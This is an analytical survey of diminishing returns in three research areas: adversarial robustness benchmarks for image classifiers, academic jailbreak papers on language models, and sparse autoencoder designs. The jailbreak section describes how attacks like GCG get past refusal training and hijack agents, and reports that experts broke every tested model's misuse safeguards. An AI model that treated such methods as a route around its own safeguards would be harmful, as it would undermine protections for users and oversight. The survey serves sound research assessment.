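The public leaderboard RobustBench makes it possible to check the claim. Its organisers test published models with a common set of attacks, including models from before the leaderboard existed, so the scores from different years are comparable. The table shows the best model by the end of each year, as the leaderboard stood in April 2026:

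| Year | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% | |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | no new record | 66.56% | 0 |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.6 |

"Plateau" describes 2021 and 2022 well but is a little strong for the whole period. The record rose by almost 8 points in the four years after 2020, compared with almost 22 in the two years before. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, which could mean nobody has beaten the record or people have stopped submitting. The best score on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, is still below 43% and comes from a 2023 paper.

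These figures allow a crude estimate of marginal returns. When the literature had over 1,000 papers, the record stood at about 60%. As more than ten thousand further papers appeared, it rose another 14 points. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because a growing share of those papers may have been about other problems and because the last points are harder to gain than the first. But even after a correction by a factor of ten, the gain per paper would be much smaller for the later papers than for the earlier ones.

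The later papers did improve accuracy on ordinary images, which the robust scores don't measure. Madry and colleagues' model got 12.9% of ordinary images wrong, about two and a half times as many as an undefended model. The 2024 record-holder got 6.3% wrong, only about one percentage point more than the undefended model. A defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary images so little is much easier to justify using.

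Most of the recent gain came from scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the current record with a model trained on 300 million artificial images, about 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. They also found that the previous record-holder had been trained inefficiently. With the same training budget, a model less than a third of the size scored almost one point higher because it was trained on more data. This useful correction came from studying how existing methods scale, not from a new kind of defence.

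### What lasted

Adversarial training is the most important survivor. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Madry and colleagues gave it the form that held up. During training, an attack alters each image as harmfully as it can within the limit, and the model then learns to classify the altered image correctly. In symbols, training looks for the model settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over permitted δ of the error on x + δ ]

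Because of the inner maximum, each training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as normal. The field did build on this earlier result. Bartoldson and colleagues still use the method, with a modified error measure and far more data, and other recent entries near the top of the leaderboard add components to models that others trained this way.

Certified smoothing avoids the problem of weak attacks. Other researchers had already proposed the technique with looser guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues proved a tight one in 2019. The classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the outcome. The organisers of RobustBench warn that randomised defences often just obstruct gradient-based attacks, but they name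 this work as an exception because of its guarantee. Models with proven robustness are usually less accurate on ordinary images, though. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses a different method, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% but labels only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

The evaluation work also remained useful. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. *RobustBench* reports that it gave lower, and so more accurate, robustness figures than the original papers in almost every case. The organisers of the RobustBench leaderboard have evaluated over 120 models with AutoAttack and share more than 80 of them through a common library, an early version of the evaluation suites that other areas now use.

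An automatic attack can't replace a skilled human attacker. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would be the record, but an attack designed for that model lowered its score to 73.10%. Another model's score dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench therefore ranks each model by the lowest score anyone has obtained for it, and invites people to submit better attacks.

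A short list of the papers that account for all this would have eight entries: the two on adversarial training, the one on smoothing, the two large refutations, the evaluation guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench. That is less than 0.1% of the nine thousand papers. A more generous list that included every defence on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard would still come to only about 1%, since the leaderboard has 98 entries and several are from the same papers.

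The short list is a judgement made with hindsight, and it leaves out theory and work on other kinds of data. It also understates how much the eight papers depended on the others. Athalye and colleagues needed several flawed defences to identify a common flaw, but nine papers were enough, and one more defence with the same flaw would have taught them very little. The same few people also appear repeatedly. Carlini worked on both refutations and the guidelines, and Madry worked on adversarial training, the guidelines and the second refutation. A few researchers who knew how to test a defence seem to have mattered more than the number of people proposing defences.

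### Why progress slowed

Bad evaluation explains much of the wasted effort but not the slowdown. Progress slowed after AutoAttack and the leaderboard gave everyone a common test in 2020, whereas it should have sped up if unreliable tests had been holding the field back. The earlier gains were not just a product of weaker tests, because the leaderboard scores old and new models in the same way. Still, the false claims made before 2020 must have done considerable harm. Carlini and colleagues complained that they made real progress hard to identify, and anyone who built on one of the 31 overstated defences was probably wasting their time.

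There is better evidence that the problem is very hard. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, 233 combinations in all, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from these quantities. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or by their estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their record model needed a little over 10^21 operations. The exact numbers are doubtful because they extrapolate far beyond any model the team trained. But under any similar curve, more papers that scale up the same method will produce small gains and require rapidly increasing amounts of computation.

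The researchers also asked why the curve levels off below 100%. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three people and GPT-4 tried to label these. On average, the people got about 64% right. If people would also correctly label all the images the model got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers counted a misclassified image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class.

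The agreement is striking, but all three people belonged to the research team, and the attacks targeted the model, not them. The invalid images account for only 28% of the model's errors. In the other 72%, the altered image still shows what it should, and the model misclassifies it. So part of the benchmark is impossible, but most of the gap is a real weakness that current methods have no practical way to fix. Carlini suggests in his talk that the rules might be too hard on the defender, because they give the attacker complete access to the model and control over every pixel.

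Crowding is harder to assess. The near-identical defences at ICLR 2018 show some overlap, but nobody has measured how much of the literature was duplication. Yearly gains fell while the literature grew roughly tenfold, and duplication alone couldn't have caused this, because extra researchers don't reduce total output even when λ is low. The remaining ideas may have become harder to find, which is an effect of φ, or fewer people may have been working on this benchmark. A third possibility, described by Chu and Evans, is that good new ideas get lost because there is too much to read. If that happened, proper tests of the neglected defences from after 2020 should find a few that beat the leaderboard, whereas they would find none if the problem is just hard.

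If a small team reached 85% with ordinary computing power and an idea that nobody had tried, the problem would turn out to be easier than the scaling curves imply, and the thousands of papers that stayed close to adversarial training would look like crowding around one approach. If the rules were relaxed so that an attacker could only query the model a limited number of times, and defences then improved quickly, that would support Carlini's suspicion about the rules.

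Gilmer and colleagues make a different criticism, that the problem has little practical relevance. They found the same basic rules in well over fifty papers, many of which cited security as their motive. They then looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to follow those rules and found none. For example, an attacker could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by knocking the sign over. Spammers design their images from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture visibly because their viewers don't mind.

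The solution to the toy problem also did not carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues took Madry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules, and let an attacker change the background without limit as long as the digit stayed readable. Accuracy fell to 0%. Gilmer and colleagues also knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system.

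Carlini and colleagues accept that the rules don't match real threats, but still consider the problem useful, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Robustness to tiny changes is therefore a necessary first step. This is a reasonable defence of the first few hundred papers, but a less convincing one for the next several thousand, since a first step is of little use until somebody takes the remaining steps. In a note to the paper he wrote with Gilmer, Goodfellow instead defends the research as basic science that may later matter for security.

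Low relevance can't directly explain why scores stopped rising, because a pointless benchmark can be easy to improve on. It could be an indirect cause if the best researchers noticed and left. Tracing what the researchers who set the early records worked on after 2020 would show whether they did. Relevance matters more for the value of the whole effort, because if it is low, even a jump from 74% to 90% would protect hardly anyone. Researchers could check this by testing the leaderboard's models, which are freely available, on the kinds of changes real attackers make, such as cropping, re-filming and added backgrounds. If the models with higher scores also did better on those, the later papers would have been worth more than Gilmer and colleagues feared.

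## Papers on jailbreak attacks

As language models came into wide use, many researchers who had studied altered images moved on to jailbreaks. Some of them now think the jailbreak literature is repeating the mistakes of the earlier work. Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, makes this complaint in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a blog post for the ICLR conference. He thinks most jailbreak papers look the same, and he compares the subject to the competition around ImageNet, in which teams spent years making small gains in accuracy on one collection of images.

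### Rando's argument

Rando starts from the idea that a jailbreak is an evaluation tool. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attack tests whether it still refuses. More generally, the attack tests how well developers can make models behave as intended.

He then argues that finding a new vulnerability teaches people more than raising the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) on a known one. The first jailbreak papers showed that manipulated inputs could get past refusal training. A few later papers showed that software could produce jailbreaks automatically, which made the problem much bigger. But the papers he keeps seeing take models already known to be vulnerable to some method, alter the method slightly, and report a 5% gain.

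His last premise is that researchers who test a model's robustness still run GCG, an automated attack from 2023, instead of the slightly better versions that followed. He concludes that researchers should avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Breaking a defence that supposedly works would qualify, as would testing new kinds of system, such as agents that act on a user's behalf. Getting past a safeguard again after its developer has patched one specific attack would not be a good enough reason, because everybody knows that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

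Even if jailbreaks are evaluation tools, a better one could still be useful, as AutoAttack was for image classifiers. A jailbreak with a higher success rate could expose overrated defences if people used it. Much of Rando's case therefore depends on his remark about GCG.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) offer some support for it in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They had a language model list the attacks mentioned in 932 papers on language model security, and GCG came up in 376 of the papers. AutoDAN, which its inventors presented at a conference in 2024, came up in 259, so GCG isn't the only attack that caught on. The counts may also include papers that mention an attack without running it.

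GCG's successors may be useful even though GCG remains popular. Researchers may stick with GCG because reviewers expect it or because it makes their results comparable with older ones. If so, they are testing new defences with an outdated tool, and they are at fault for ignoring better attacks. Even so, the improved attacks don't improve anyone's measurements if nobody adopts them.

### How many attacks are new

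Rando gives examples to support his claim about most papers, but nobody seems to have checked it by sorting jailbreak papers into those that expose a new vulnerability and those that exploit a known one. Iyer and colleagues did record how many attacks each paper presented as new. Of the 863 papers that contained attacks on finished models, 712 included jailbreaks.

| Period | Papers | Attacks claimed as new | Share of all attack mentions | New attacks per paper |
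|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| From January 2026 | 259 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The table leaves out the first half of 2023, which had only three papers. The last row covers little more than three months, because the researchers took their list of papers from a public database in April 2026.

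The share of mentions that were new fell by almost half and has since regained almost half of that loss. This share is a poor measure of returns because it drops when authors follow good practice and compare their attack with more of the earlier ones. The number of new attacks per paper avoids this problem. In these figures, it did not decline between early 2024 and early 2026, even though there were far more papers by the end of that period.

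One reason to distrust this result is that a paper about an attack usually needs a new attack to get published, so the figure would stay slightly above one whether or not the attacks taught anybody anything. Rando complains about these same papers.

Iyer and colleagues sorted 2,521 distinct attacks into 401 types, about six per type. The largest type holds 126 attacks, 40 of which their inventors called new, but Iyer and colleagues consider it too broad and want to split it. Automated methods for generating attacks, which include GCG, look the most crowded. The 606 papers that mention these methods introduced an average of only 0.45 new ones each, and Iyer and colleagues say that work on them has shifted from discovery to refinement. The average for jailbreaks is 0.88. Three of the four smaller categories are lower, at 0.73 to 0.77, and only attacks that disrupt a service are higher, at 0.94.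 By this measure, jailbreaks, the largest category, show no sign of exhaustion except in the methods for generating attacks.

Outright duplication seems rare, but the evidence is weak. When Iyer and colleagues reviewed suspicious claims of novelty, they found five cases in which a paper presented an existing attack as new without crediting it, and let more than 1,100 other claims stand. Their checks could catch a repeat only if both versions ended up under the same name, and attack names in this literature are inconsistent. GCG alone has 29 names. The database is also incomplete. It had only eight of the 26 eligible attack papers that an independent survey cites. If that small sample is typical, the literature is about three times as large as the database.

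The same records show researchers moving towards the newer systems that Rando recommends. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of distinct attacks aimed at getting past a model's safety training fell from 92% to 74%, while the share that take over agents and their tools grew from 5% to 16%.

### The comparison with buffer overflows

Rando's example of a healthier field is research on buffer overflows, errors in which a program accesses memory beyond the end of a buffer, the space reserved for some data. *Real World*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Systems*, explains that the C language doesn't check for this automatically, and that in the worst cases an attacker can gain control of the whole computer. Rando says that after the first famous paper, the contributions that mattered were defences against the error or fundamentally new ways of exploiting it, and that researchers didn't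 write hundreds of academic papers that each added one more overflow attack.

This works better as advice than as an account of history. According to *The Bug That Won't Die*, the famous paper came out in 1996 in Phrack, a magazine rather than an academic journal. Some later work on attacks appeared on mailing lists and websites. The lack of academic papers doesn't show that people stopped producing variations, since they could have published them elsewhere. Jailbreak researchers could likewise report small variations to the developer or add them to a public database. A short report takes much less time to write and review than a conference paper and can be just as useful to the people who maintain the safeguard.

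The defenders also understood the attacks they faced better than anyone understands jailbreaks. One of Rando's examples of an important defence is the stack canary. *Stack Canaries* (Lettieri, 2023) describes it as a way to limit the damage from undiscovered programming errors by exploiting a limitation of one type of overflow attack. Engineers could design such a defence because they knew precisely what the attacker had to do. More examples of jailbreaks might still help researchers work out what successful attacks have in common, but they would have to study many attacks together, and a paper that adds one more doesn't do that.

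### Three replies

The ICLR Blogposts version of the post includes three replies that Rando collected from other researchers. One is that people can't easily judge the impact of their work in advance and tend to believe that their own paper is the one worth writing. Rando agrees and suggests consulting colleagues and outside reviewers while a project is still an idea. This helps with bias, but not with uncertainty about what will matter. His broader advice can still hold under some uncertainty, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how much a single paper will matter. It only requires that researchers learn less, on average, from the next hundred variations on a known attack than from a hundred papers on a less crowded problem.

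Other colleagues told Rando that even incremental work attracts people to the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would still prefer those people to work on more promising problems, where they are more likely to achieve something that wouldn't have happened without them. This is a good answer for training, because a newcomer can learn to attack safeguards by testing a defence that no outsider has examined, and the result will be more useful than another variation on a known attack.

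The third reply is that AI systems are getting more robust in practice. Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the improvement to closed commercial systems with many components. These systems protect users from existing risks, but people have broken every one of them in some way, and they are getting harder for outsiders to evaluate.

### Why progress is hard to see

Rando and three co-authors, including Nicholas Carlini, developed that answer into a longer argument in the ICML paper *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They cover six areas of adversarial ML (the study of machine learning systems under attack), including jailbreaks, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

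Jailbreak success is harder to measure than the success of an attack on an image classifier, where anyone can count the wrong labels. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's output is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Researchers at first searched outputs for set phrases. They now usually ask another language model to judge the outputs, but that model makes errors of its own. People without specialist knowledge also struggle to tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work.

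A 2026 dispute concerns a reported jailbreak that led to export controls on the model Claude Fable 5. According to the security expert Kate Moussouris, whom the programmer and blogger Simon Willison cites, the researchers had got the model to fix flawed code. Moussouris and Willison both think it absurd to restrict a model for this, since fixing code is an ordinary part of a coding model's job.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is when used for cyberattacks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware, the ratings depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Readers would learn more about a new attack from such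 ratings than from its success rate. The ratings would be less useful for comparing attacks from different years, because what attackers can already do changes as other models and tools improve. The Forum advises against relying on the scale while it is collecting comments on the draft.

The limits on the attacker are just as unclear. Image researchers restricted how much an attacker could change a picture, because turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog doesn't show a flaw in the classifier. That kind of restriction doesn't make sense for jailbreaks, because there is some content a model should never produce, whatever the user types. The attacker can write anything and, if the model is open, can also retrain it. But some inputs that produce harmful output are uninteresting, such as a request to repeat harmful text the user supplied. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no clear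 standard for which attacks count as valid or novel. This also makes crowding hard to measure, because without a standard nobody can say how many distinct questions the papers address.

Results are also hard to repeat. RobustBench's organisers could still test 2018 classifiers years later because the models were public and didn't change. Many important language models are closed, and their developers update them without notice, so researchers often can't tell which version they attacked. *SoK* (2026), a paper on robustness against jailbreaks, says that an attack may stop working on a newer version of the same model. It also compares 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 of which judge attacks by success rate alone. A paper whose main result is a success rate can therefore lose much of its value within a few model releases. For closed models, nobody can compile yearly records like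 the ones for CIFAR-10.

Rando and colleagues also say that people still find stronger jailbreaks than software does, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people. The claim about jailbreaks relies on a 2024 study and may already be out of date. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that worked even against the best-defended systems.

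The paper also discusses several opposing views. One is that the untidiness is a good sign, because researchers are finally studying attackers as they really are and have mostly avoided inventing toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length.

Rando and colleagues question whether jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model can express the same knowledge in many ways. The argument that they should be easier is that a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole without ever giving a cat that label. Rando and colleagues also doubt defences that look for warning signs in a model's internal activations, because similar defences for image classifiers failed against later attacks.

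Some researchers would settle for several imperfect layers of protection that make failure less likely. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret. Other researchers think the field is already making progress. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models may well be harder to attack, but that nobody knows by how much without reliable tests.

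They accept two reasons for writing a paper in this area. One is to study a real security problem, where a vague definition of harm is acceptable as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. The other is to advance scientific understanding, which requires a narrow problem that can be defined formally. Authors should state their purpose so that readers can judge the paper by it. A 5% gain with a familiar attack would rarely serve either purpose.

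But the advice about narrow problems has an awkward precedent in research on image classifiers. The standard problem there was narrow and formal, and it attracted thousands of papers with little demonstrated use in real systems. A similar problem for jailbreaks would make progress measurable, but it would also give researchers a score to compete over, which is what Rando disliked about ImageNet. The problem would be most useful if somebody regularly checked whether high-scoring methods also protected real systems.

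### Tests of deployed safeguards

Whether safeguards are improving depends on what we mean by robustness. Average-case robustness is how well a model resists a typical attempt, while worst-case robustness is how well it resists the best attack anyone could find. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds, and better safeguards cut that to one in a thousand. Average-case robustness has improved a hundredfold, and the developer has a hundred times as many chances to notice the attacker. But an attacker who can keep trying will still get through after about a thousand attempts. Rando and colleagues think that average-case robustness may be improving but that worst-case robustness has barely changed.

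Outside testers have measured how much effort it takes to break a system. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to defeat the second's. They still broke every system they tested, and protection was much weaker for some systems and types of request than for others.

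In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published similar results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It ran the same attacks on four leading models. Two withstood all of them, and the attacks broke the other two at little cost. FAR.AI warns that the results don't certify the two stronger models as secure, because it left out some attacks and an expert could do better than its automated tests.

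A determined expert could still get through in 2025 and early 2026, so these results don't refute the claim about the worst case. But "not making any progress" is too strong for the best-defended systems, because many people who could have copied a ten-minute attack can't carry out one that takes an expert a whole working day.

It is less clear that jailbreak papers produced this progress. The institute attributes it to better safety training, real-time monitoring, and companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, also credits engineering investment rather than more intelligent models. In the institute's data, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Finding jailbreaks clearly helps make models more robust, but a company's own testers can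 do much of that work without writing a paper.

FAR.AI's results are more informative about the value of further papers. It built its tests by breaking known jailbreaks into parts and recombining them, so existing knowledge of attacks was useful for testing models' defences. But every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. Another attack paper would therefore do little for users of the two weaker models, whose developers would need to adopt protections that their competitors already use.

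These tests don't show how much developers learned from academic papers rather than from their own staff or public forums. Developers could show this by publishing a list of the outside papers that led them to change a safeguard. If papers on small variations of known attacks often appeared on the list, Rando would have underestimated such papers.

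## Variants of the sparse autoencoder

Unlike jailbreak researchers, researchers who develop sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had an agreed measure of success almost from the start. Between May and July 2024 alone, they published five new designs, most of which aimed to score better on it. But a good score doesn't show that an SAE is useful. Several teams tested usefulness directly in 2025 and 2026, so it is possible to check what the new designs achieved.

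### How an SAE works

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model stores more concepts than it has numbers, and each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If only a few concepts are present at a time, it might be possible to work out which ones they are. An SAE attempts this in three steps:

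1. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias to each result, and replaces negative results with zero: h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E).
2. The result, h, is the sparse feature vector. It has many more entries than x, but nearly all of them are zero. Each nonzero entry indicates how strongly one feature is active.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strength, which gives an approximate copy of the activation: x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

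Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of h)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most entries of h to zero.

For example, take an activation with only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an SAE with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let λ be 1 and leave out the decoder's bias. If the encoder uses the same three directions as weights, it gets 3, 4 and 5 before adding the biases. With biases of −3, −4 and −0.5, the feature vector is (0, 0, 4.5), and the decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). Here is how this compares with two other feature vectors:

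| Feature vector h | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

A loss of 4.75 is the lowest possible with these directions. The penalty leaves only one feature active, as intended, but it also makes that feature's value too small. Researchers call this shrinkage, and much of the work on new designs was meant to eliminate it.

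### What each variant changed

The usual score for an SAE is its reconstruction error at a given sparsity (measured by the average number of active features). In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven designs on this and other measures, using more than 200 SAEs they trained. The table lists six of the designs, with dates from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). The ranks are for SAEs with fewer than 100 active features.

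| Design | Published | Main change | Rank for reconstruction (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | October 2023 | the original design | 7 |
| Gated | May 2024 | one calculation selects the active features, another sets their strength | 4 |
| TopK | June 2024 | keeps only the k largest values | 2 |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | a learned threshold for each feature | 3 |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 | keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs | 1 |
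| Matryoshka | December 2024 | nested groups of features, each of which must work without the later ones | 5 |

The missing design, p-annealing, changes the sparsity penalty and came sixth.

In the example above, a TopK SAE with k = 1 and no biases would keep the 5 and discard the 3 and the 4, so it would reconstruct the input perfectly. A JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 4.5 would give the same result, because it sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A Gated SAE also avoids most of the shrinkage, because its penalty affects which features are selected, not how strong they are. BatchTopK improves on TopK by letting complicated inputs use more features than simple ones.

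Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs were published within twelve weeks of each other and address the same problem. Their mechanisms differ, but each additional solution adds less once a good one exists. The newer designs did improve reconstruction, although most of the differences between them disappear when an SAE uses 100 to 500 active features.

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the score with an extreme case. An SAE with unlimited features could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with just one active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

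### Feature absorption

Researchers discovered a more realistic defect by examining what SAEs had learned. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 and called it feature absorption. It can occur whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The penalty is lower if the SAE has one feature for pigs, which also includes the mammal direction, and another for all mammals except pigs. Only one feature then needs to be active in a text about pigs, where a person would expect both a pig feature and a mammal feature.

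The same thing happens in the numerical example if the model's real concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation contains both. The correct feature vector is then (3, 4, 0), which has the highest loss in the table. Training would favour the third feature, which merges the two concepts.

Absorption makes features unreliable in ways their labels don't show. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might respond to 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5% because other features have absorbed them. Anyone who used such a feature for monitoring would miss those cases. Larger SAEs usually have more absorption, so adding features to improve reconstruction can make this problem worse.

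Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their first group of features has to reconstruct the activation without any specialised features. A feature for "mammals except pigs" does badly in that group because there is no pig feature to fill the gap. In SAEBench, absorption hardly increased with size for Matryoshka SAEs, but it clearly worsened with size for all the other designs.

This is the best example in SAE research of papers building on one another. Chanin and colleagues identified a defect, Karvonen and colleagues turned it into a standard test, and a new design reduced the defect. That design scored slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction, the usual measure, so researchers who looked only at that score would have thought it an inferior design.

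### Detecting known concepts

If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, its features should make those concepts easier to detect. The natural baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations to detect a given property. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google.

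For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a classifier on them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, a common type of linear probe. Since SAEs discard some information, the researchers expected them to lose when there was plenty of clean data. They therefore also tested four harder conditions:

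- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2
- unbalanced classes, with 5% to 95% positive examples
- wrong labels on up to half the training examples
- test examples of a different kind from the training examples, such as translations into another language

Comparing many SAE classifiers with a single baseline would have given the SAEs more chances to win by luck. For ordinary, scarce and unbalanced data, the team instead chose methods as a practitioner might. They picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE classifiers, and compared the two choices on separate test data. With ordinary data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets when SAEs were included, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. For wrong labels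 and altered test examples, the validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE classifier did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on altered examples.

In one failure, a feature that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the text was translated into French. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one.

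The team also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 to see whether newer ones did better. Performance rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels concluded that the improvement in reconstruction had not carried over to this task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile run its own test on a task closer to safety, detecting requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported the results that March in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

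A linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar examples, with an AUC of about 0.999. The best single SAE feature did worse. Combinations of five or more features came close, but they lost more accuracy on unfamiliar examples than the linear probe did. The team had predicted the opposite for good SAEs. Part of the reason is that SAEs lose relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar examples but by only 0.002 on familiar ones.

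The team made SAE research a lower priority. It said that these results alone would not have justified the decision, but other groups had also reported failures in using SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the few successes mostly involved narrow tasks. The team speculated that the interpretability community had invested somewhat too much in SAEs. It wanted much less effort to go into improving reconstruction and more into understanding the defects of SAEs, but did not call for an end to the research.

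### Steering a model's output

SAEs might still be useful for changing what a model does. To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher fixes a feature at a high value while the model writes, which should make the text contain the corresponding concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other methods on two sizes of Gemma-2, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model gave each text three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a text that got a zero on any of them scored zero overall.

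Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training of the model). SAEs were not competitive. They also did worse than other methods at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods takes the average activation for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

Unlike an SAE, that method needs labelled examples. But Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate their 144 training examples per concept for less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept. Avoiding labels therefore saves very little money for any concept that a researcher can describe in words.

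*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on features with poor labels. A language model had written the labels after looking at texts that activated each feature. Such labels can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but had a label about names of researchers and scientific authors. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAEs came close to a common form of fine-tuning on AxBench's scoring but were still worse than prompting.

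This correction is useful because it shows that some of the failure came from the labels and not from the features, but it doesn't show that a user can steer towards any concept. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, and one of those filters selected features likely to affect the output, whereas AxBench started from a random sample of features, many of which may not steer anything well.

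### Whether SAEs find the real features

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers can check whether an SAE has found the true features only on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity, then counted how many of the known directions it found.

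In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK found 43% of the directions, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. In a simpler version, where all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200 directions and BatchTopK found 3.

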